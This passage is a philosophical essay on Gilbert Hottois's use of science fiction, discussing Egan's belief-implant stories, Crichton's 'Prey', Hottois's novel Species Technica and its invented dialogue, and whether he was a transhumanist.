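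The French philosopher Thierry Hoquet has since used fiction in this way. His book *Les Presque humains*, which La Vie des idées (2021) reviewed, treats the "almost-human" characters of science fiction and fantasy as thought experiments on the limits of the human. Hoquet says that the almost-human is also us, because any of us could lose our place in common humanity. This strengthens Habermas's worry, since it matters a great deal who sets those limits, but the book also shows how someone can examine them without wanting to abolish them.

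### Buying a conviction

Hottois's best example is "Axiomatic" (1990), a short story by the Australian writer Greg Egan about a market in beliefs. Customers inhale an implant the size of a grain of sand, which travels to the brain and releases tiny robots. These rewire the connections between neurons so that the customer holds a chosen conviction, either for a set time or permanently. The shops sell erotic implants, religious ones and one for secular humanism, but none for hesitant agnosticism, because there is no demand for it.

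A robber shot and killed Mark Carver's wife, Amy, in a bank. Several years later the killer leaves prison. Carver still grieves and wants revenge, but he also believes that human life is sacred and opposes the death penalty. He orders a custom implant that will convince him for three days that human life has no value. Even then he hesitates, and wonders whether he will need a second implant to persuade himself to inhale the first.

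Carver inhales the implant, confronts the killer and, more or less by accident in Hottois's account, shoots him while the man is trying to explain himself. When the three days are over, Carver's doubts return. He goes back and buys a permanent implant to enjoy the freedom that comes with certainty.

One character argues that the implants don't harm free will but allow people to exercise it. Hottois puts two exclamation marks after this in his notes, but the argument has some merit. Carver presumably did not choose his belief in the sanctity of life, but he chose and paid for the implant, knowing what it would do. If choosing a conviction makes it one's own, the conviction he bought is more his own than the belief he already had.

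The Carver who buys the implant would condemn what he later does with it. He arranges for his later self to do the killing, as if that self were someone else, and Hottois remarks on how each step carries him a little further from responsibility. The second purchase, which makes his certainty permanent, is worse because it is unclear which Carver is choosing. He has already spent three days without his old scruples, and part of what he wants is to regain what he remembers of that time.

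In Egan's novel *Quarantine* (1992), such implants, now called "mods", are everywhere, and Hottois uses the novel to ask who chooses one desire over another, and on what basis. Users can replace hunger with a factual message about their blood chemistry. The main character, Nick, has a mod that simulates his dead wife, so he never has to mourn her. An organisation has also installed a mod that makes him loyal to it. Nick did not choose this loyalty, but it feels like his own. People who can have any desire they like must decide which desires to want, and they can only decide on the basis of desires they already have. Hottois leaves the question open.

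As Hottois reads him, Egan thinks that whether freedom and personal identity survive this sort of engineering is a question to be settled by experiment. That seems doubtful, because if researchers interviewed Nick, he would sincerely tell them that he is loyal of his own free will, but the implant would produce that answer whether or not it was true.

The same difficulty comes up in another Egan story, "Learning to Be Me", where every child receives at birth a crystal computer that gradually copies the brain. Each person must eventually switch to the crystal and live on without the brain, and cannot wait too long, because the crystal would also copy the brain's decline with age. The narrator finally switches and feels fairly well, but Hottois notes that this does not show whether he is still the same person.

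A philosopher could have stated the central puzzle of "Axiomatic" in two sentences about a pill. Egan adds a shop that sells beliefs, and observes that people who could buy any belief would not buy doubt. This is the kind of social consequence Asimov had in mind, and a two-sentence version would probably have left it out.

### The fearful and the welcoming

In the lecture, Hottois uses Egan to represent one of three traditions in science fiction, and he traces each tradition to a different candidate for the origin of the genre. The British writer Brian Aldiss started his history of the genre with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). Shelley wanted the terror of the Gothic novel without its ghosts, so she drew it from the natural sciences. Gernsback's magazines represent the opposite attitude, delight in invention.

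Maurice Renard is harder to classify, and Hottois places Egan in his tradition. In 1909 Renard was already writing about "enhancing" prostheses that would strengthen the senses and muscles. He thought the aeroplane went further, since it takes people into the element of another species. Such progress does more than add to comfort, and Renard thought it was less clear where it led.

Hottois's posthumous *La science-fiction* (2022) covers the same ground at greater length. He starts with the term "science fiction" and Gernsback, discusses Renard's rival name for the genre, the "scientific marvellous", and weighs whether the genre began with Gernsback or Shelley. He then turns to much older ancestors, including Lucian's imaginary voyages in space and the astronomer Johannes Kepler. The starting point affects the argument about ethics, because a critic who begins with Shelley makes fear the genre's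 founding emotion. Hottois had reason to show that fear was only one of several.

Hottois chose Michael Crichton's *Prey* (2002) to represent the fearful tradition. In the novel, a Californian company builds swarms of microscopic robots in a remote desert laboratory, officially as a medical camera but really for the Defense Department. Some escape and reproduce. They learn from experience and follow a program modelled on predators, and eventually they take over human bodies and use them for their own purposes. Hottois points out that despite the book's scientific references, the swarms behave like ghosts and vampires.

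Robert Forward's *The Flight of the Dragonfly* (1984), by contrast, presents technology as welcome. Forward was a physicist with several patents, and he ended the novel with a long technical report on its inventions. Computers run his starship through the "Christmas Bush", a glittering robot with six arms. Each arm branches into arms a third of its size, and so on down to hairs a few thousandths of a millimetre long. Any part can detach and work alone. Small pieces clean the ship, and each crew member has an insect-sized one that monitors their health. Hottois valued the book as an antidote to the fear and catastrophe that he thought dominated science fiction's picture of technoscience.

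This admission makes it harder to answer the charge that popular science fiction has taught the public to fear science. Hottois cites a reply by the literary scholar Domna Pastourmatzi, who says the charge overstates the genre's influence and relies on films, comics and games. But *Prey* is a novel, and Hottois considers it important because hundreds of thousands of people have read it. Pastourmatzi's point about influence also does little to help him, because he recommends science fiction as a way to awaken interest in science and philosophy. If the genre has too little influence to spread fear, it presumably has too little to awaken that interest.

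There is some evidence that science fiction influences public debate. In January 2010, opponents of nanotechnology were repeatedly preventing official public debates in French cities, with *1984* as their main reference. Isabelle Jarry, a novelist and Orwell specialist on the commission that organised the debates, protested that Orwell had blamed the political use of technologies, never the technologies themselves. Hottois concedes that the genre is a rich source of rhetoric for both enthusiasts and opponents.

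Hottois offers a better answer, which is to use the frightening books in class. Students who have enjoyed *Prey* can go through its claims one at a time and separate the plausible from the absurd. John C. Bean of the University of Virginia began this kind of analysis in 2009. He judged that the novel's robots might well communicate and copy themselves but could not see or steer as Crichton describes, and that Crichton wrongly assumes matter behaves the same way at very different scales. Hottois says this work educates people more than the novel does. The claim is reasonable and fairly easy to test, though he offers no results from classes.

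In his last years, Hottois applied the method to enhancement. In *Transhumanism in Science-Fiction*, Hottois (2017) discusses novels about cyborgs and superhumans, some of whom change themselves for medical reasons and others to leave the human condition behind. He draws out the questions the characters face, such as what a person is. In the 2022 book, as quoted by Missa, he calls trans/posthumanism the underlying philosophy of science fiction at the turn of the millennium, and finds in it both a revival of utopian hope and much apocalyptic dread.

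Some critics now worry more about fiction that inspires hope for technology than about fiction that inspires dread. Fauvel (2025), in *Le futur sera-t-il posthumain ?*, argues that transhumanist fiction makes technological enhancement seem so plausible that people come to see it as the only possible human future. Hottois would have to take this seriously, because even a hundred novels give a one-sided view if they all assume enhancement, just as reading only Huxley does. "Axiomatic" at least escapes the criticism, because Carver's implant works exactly as the shop promised and few readers will want one.

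## His novel Species Technica and the dialogue he added to it

Hottois had himself written a story of this kind nine years before Egan published "Axiomatic". *Species Technica* is a thriller about a philosopher who approves of research into going beyond the human, until he finds out what some of the researchers have done to his family. Hottois wrote it in 1981 but didn't publish it until 2002, together with a long philosophical dialogue about it.

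### Two weeks at Easter

Missa gives the fullest account of how the novel was written, in his 2021 article and again in a chapter of *Ce que le cinéma dit (ou ne dit pas) de la bioéthique*, a collection edited by Lassalas and Borges (2023). Hottois wrote it "very quickly", in about two weeks of the Easter holidays, at his country house near Durbuy in the Belgian Ardennes. He was intellectually exhausted and felt, much as Wittgenstein had after finishing the *Tractatus*, that he had said everything he could say as a philosopher. His thesis had led him to the cosmic wall, and he later wrote that its conclusion implied "the impossibility or the vanity" of carrying it further. He therefore turned the thesis into a novel.

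Gérard Klein, a French science fiction writer and editor, was one of the readers who assessed the manuscript. He found it too conceptual and difficult for a series with a popular readership, and no publisher took it in the 1980s. Vrin, a philosophy publisher, eventually published the novel in a series that Hottois edited.

### Gillian at Gador

The story takes place in the near future. André Gillian, a philosopher from Brussels, has published *Species Technica. Pour une philosophie du Futur*, in which he cautiously supports research into surpassing the human by technical means. Professor Alcherson admires the book and invites him to lecture at the biocybernetics institute he directs at Gador in Andalusia. Meanwhile, someone has kidnapped Gillian's wife and son, and he is looking for them.

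Gador turns out to belong to a network run by the Technoscients, who are secretly trying to modify human beings and combine them with machines. Their enemies are the Anarchecs (from "Anarchécologie Internationale"), terrorist groups hostile to technoscience. The conflict between the two has made the old division between left and right obsolete. Gillian blames the Anarchecs for the kidnapping, and his search takes him on to the United States.

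The Technoscients' main project, code-named "Son of Man", is to build a "mosaic cyborg", a network of computers coupled to human nerve tissue. The cyborg is supposed to give a team of Technoscients the instructions for building an "entity to come", after which humanity can make way. Gillian then learns that this project, not the Anarchecs, is responsible for his family's disappearance. Its director, Professor Spinrad, has done Gillian the "honour" of removing his son's brain and making it part of the cyborg. Gillian tries to destroy the creature, but Spinrad's associates capture him and use technical means to drive him into dementia.

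The ending turns Hottois's contrast between the symbolic and the operative against Gillian, who teaches it. Others act on his brain instead of refuting or persuading him.

### The lecture and the son

Early in the novel, Gillian gives his first lecture at Gador. He says that the human being of tomorrow has yet to be invented, in the technological sense of the word, and that the result may not deserve the name "human". It might be a cyborg, a genetically remodelled being or both. He then asks whether anyone has the right to take the human apart to make something we know nothing about. Perhaps engineers should only preserve *homo naturalis*, the human being that evolution produced. Or perhaps good and evil are values peculiar to *Homo sapiens* and cannot guide a process that leads beyond the species.

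He leaves these questions open, but a few pages later he says he is convinced that someone, somewhere, will always try whatever is possible, which he thinks is a good thing. He is also convinced that the religious, moral, political and social forces against it are extremely powerful. "Man is very well preserved!" he remarks. Because he fears that this preservation will leave man dried out or rotten, he leans toward trying what is possible.

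The plot gives a concrete example of what the lecture describes. Spinrad tries what is possible, and he tries it on Gillian's son. Gillian does not react by wondering whether good and evil still apply. A novelist has to say whom technoscience rebuilds. A treatise can just say "the human" or "the species", so a reader can agree that someone will always try what is possible without thinking about the person they will try it on.

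Professor Jauret, a character in the dialogue, is modelled on Jean Paumen, who supervised Hottois's thesis and later became his colleague and friend. Paumen had written his own thesis on Karl Jaspers, the German philosopher who held that people enter the life of the spirit only when they become aware of their limits. Hottois opposed this ethics of finitude all his life and called it a "symbolic sublimation" of the human condition, but he describes Jauret with great affection. Jauret cares about particular people who suffer and cross his path, and does not claim to be rescuing the essence of man. He has no answer to the questions that research raises and knows that he belongs to the past. He is Gillian's friend but does not share his ideas.

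The case is too easy in one respect, because a supporter of human enhancement can condemn Spinrad without changing any of their opinions. Kidnapping a child and removing his brain is wrong whatever one thinks of human nature. A cyborg made with tissue from willing donors would have been a much harder test of Gillian's views. Hottois's plot combines the question of whether people may make a successor to humanity with the question of whether they may use others for it without consent, and the horror of the crime makes it difficult to think about the first question.

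### The books with the same initials

Gillian's book has the same title as the novel he appears in, and the same initials, ST, as Hottois's 1984 treatise *Le signe et la technique*. In the dialogue, Hottois describes the novel as a *mise en abyme* of his own life, using the French term for a picture that contains a smaller copy of itself. He adds that the treatise "formulates conceptually" what the novel expresses "in a metaphorical and narrative manner".

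The dates complicate this, because the treatise did not exist in 1981. Unless Hottois revised the manuscript before publishing it, he invented Gillian's book three years before he published its real counterpart. He may have chosen the treatise's title to match, or he may have noticed the coincidence later. Either way, the novel seems not to have been the last word he expected it to be, since he was soon writing philosophy again, if only to condense the thesis.

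Hottois's description also makes the two books sound more alike than they are. Jauret and the son appear only in the novel, which leaves out most of the treatise's argument. Klein's verdict would be hard to dispute if the novel only put the treatise into images. The Technoscients expect the cyborg to complete evolution, and so share the illusion of steering evolution that Hottois attacks in the treatise. A reader who knows the treatise will see that they have misunderstood technoscience, but one who has read only the novel could easily take Spinrad for a consistent follower of Gillian.

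Neither book could describe what comes after humanity. In *Philosophie et idéologies trans/posthumanistes* (2017), the last book he published in his lifetime, Hottois calls science fiction an ideal place to test the limits of the human symbolically, but says it cannot claim to cross them without losing whatever makes a story possible and readable. The best writers take the reader to those limits. In *Species Technica*, Hottois stays there by writing characters who cannot imagine humanity's successor either and are therefore building a machine to design it.

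### A partly invented conversation

The dialogue begins on page 179 of a 347-page volume, so it is nearly as long as the novel. Hottois presents it as an exchange with Missa that ran from the summer to the winter of 2001. According to Missa, no such sustained conversation took place. Hottois, who had already lent him the 1981 version, asked him to reread the novel and send questions, which Missa did by email. Hottois used some of these and made up many others, which he attributed to Missa. One library catalogue lists *Species technica* (2002) under the genres "Interviews" and "Fiction", and both suit the dialogue.

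Hottois may well have found it easier to criticise his younger self through another person's voice in an invented dialogue. But where he wrote both the questions and the answers, readers learn which objections he was willing to consider, but not how he responded to ones he had not expected.

Hottois still held the same view about the direction of change. He writes that the growth of technoscientific knowledge and power is emancipating, and that "operative transcendence is liberating". This is surprising because he had just published a story in which that kind of transcendence leads to a boy losing his brain and his father going mad.

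Hottois comes closest to dealing with the problem when he discusses how change should happen. Missa quotes the dialogue to show the principle behind Hottois's work in bioethics, that people should negotiate such changes to cause the least suffering and allow the most flourishing. Gillian had welcomed the invention of the future "at any price", but Hottois now cares about the suffering it may cause. By his principle, Spinrad is plainly in the wrong because he negotiated with nobody.

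The standard is less clear when a change might increase suffering for some people and open great possibilities for others, because Hottois gives no rule for weighing one against the other. His thesis that the future is opaque adds a difficulty, since people cannot bargain over consequences that nobody can foresee. They can at most negotiate one step at a time and reopen the agreement when they see the results. Hottois valued pragmatic consensus partly because it leaves the debate open.

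Hottois came to disagree with Gillian in much less than twenty years. In his short 1984 book on ethics, he distinguished three policies: to try everything that technoscience makes possible, to preserve natural humanity, or to try some possibilities and not others. Gillian leans towards the first. Hottois rejected the first two as oversimplifications and chose the third out of prudence.

### Was Gillian's creator a transhumanist?

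Missa regards Gillian as Hottois's double, even though Hottois says in the dialogue that the novel is not autobiographical. Both Gillian and Hottois are philosophers from Brussels who write about the technical future of the species, and Gillian's lecture contains the main theses of Hottois's early books. Missa concedes that Gillian attacks the opponents of technoscience more fiercely than Hottois did.

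Missa makes too much of the resemblance. He repeatedly honours Hottois with a phrase from the novel, "theorist of the technological mutation of man". In the novel, the phrase appears when Gillian is wondering whether it was a mistake to come to Gador in that role, and it turns out that it was. Missa also writes that Hottois was "rather favourable" to research on surpassing the human, but he takes these words from the novel's description of Gillian. It is more accurate to say that Hottois gave Gillian his own opinions and then put him in a situation where they were hard to live with.

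Missa also concludes that Hottois was a transhumanist philosopher "from adolescence to his last breath". Transhumanism is a movement, at first mainly British and American, whose supporters want people to be able to improve their bodies and minds by technical means. One of the questions Missa actually sent in 2001 was about this movement, and Hottois answered that he had not known it existed. He recognised its questions as his own but agreed with Missa's suggestion that it was simplistic and naively optimistic. He called himself more prudent, "not out of fear" but because he thought the matter far more complex, ambivalent, distant and slow. He added that these transhumanists might be the true idealists of tomorrow.

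Someone can hold a movement's ideas without having heard of it, and Hottois was using the word "transhuman" in 1976. But the claim about his adolescence conflicts with his own notes, where he says there was nothing philosophical about his early reading. The evidence from the thesis is also weaker than Missa suggests. Missa relies on its closing remark about human dignity and the risk of negating human nature. Hottois wrote only of dignity "seeking to assert itself" in that risk, but Missa writes that it *must* do so, which turns what may be a description into a recommendation. Missa also leaves out Hottois's disclaimer of any exaltation, though he had quoted it earlier. This omission is less serious, because people can recommend a risk without enthusiasm.

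The case is much stronger for his last decade. In 2017 Hottois proposed, as a hypothesis, that "ethically conscious" anthropotechnics, meaning technique applied to human beings, was the best long-term bet for the species and its descendants. In a lecture, he defined transhumanism as encouraging people, on a voluntary basis, to enhance their capacities indefinitely by material technologies. Someone who accepts the bet is very close to being a transhumanist by this definition. The definition excludes what Spinrad does, because it requires enhancement to be voluntary.

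Hottois still kept his distance from much of the transhumanist movement. In *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme* (2013), he defends a "moderate" and "well understood" transhumanism, which he considers a progressive humanism that has caught up with science. He warns that its evolutionary outlook is dangerous because people could apply it in a crude, brutal and unfeeling way and produce a barbaric posthuman world. This is a fair description of the Technoscients. He also complains about the gushing optimism of a 2002 report sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, whose contributors expected direct brain-machine links to improve performance in industry, research and combat. *Esquisse d'une caractérisation philosophique du transhumanisme* (2015) sets aside short-term prophecy and fascination with gadgets, and treats transhumanism as a philosophy of technique and evolution. Missa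 calls this attitude a "modest and prudent" transhumanism, which seems right for these years.

Deprez (2018), who reviewed the 2017 book in *Humain, transhumain*, notes that Hottois never declares himself a transhumanist in it, although his sympathy is clear. Deprez doubts that the movement is as sober as Hottois presents it. Hottois argued that it was not utopian because the improvement it seeks has no fixed content and no end. Deprez replies that the American inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted an immortal "human 2.0" for 2045, which sounds very much like a prophecy.

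Deprez also questions whether enhancement would be voluntary. If people compete for jobs with enhanced rivals, they may be unable in practice to exercise their right to stay as they are. Hottois did not foresee this danger in *Species Technica*, where the Technoscients take what they need by force. It is also a problem for his idea of negotiated change, because people who would lose their livelihood by refusing are in a poor position to negotiate.
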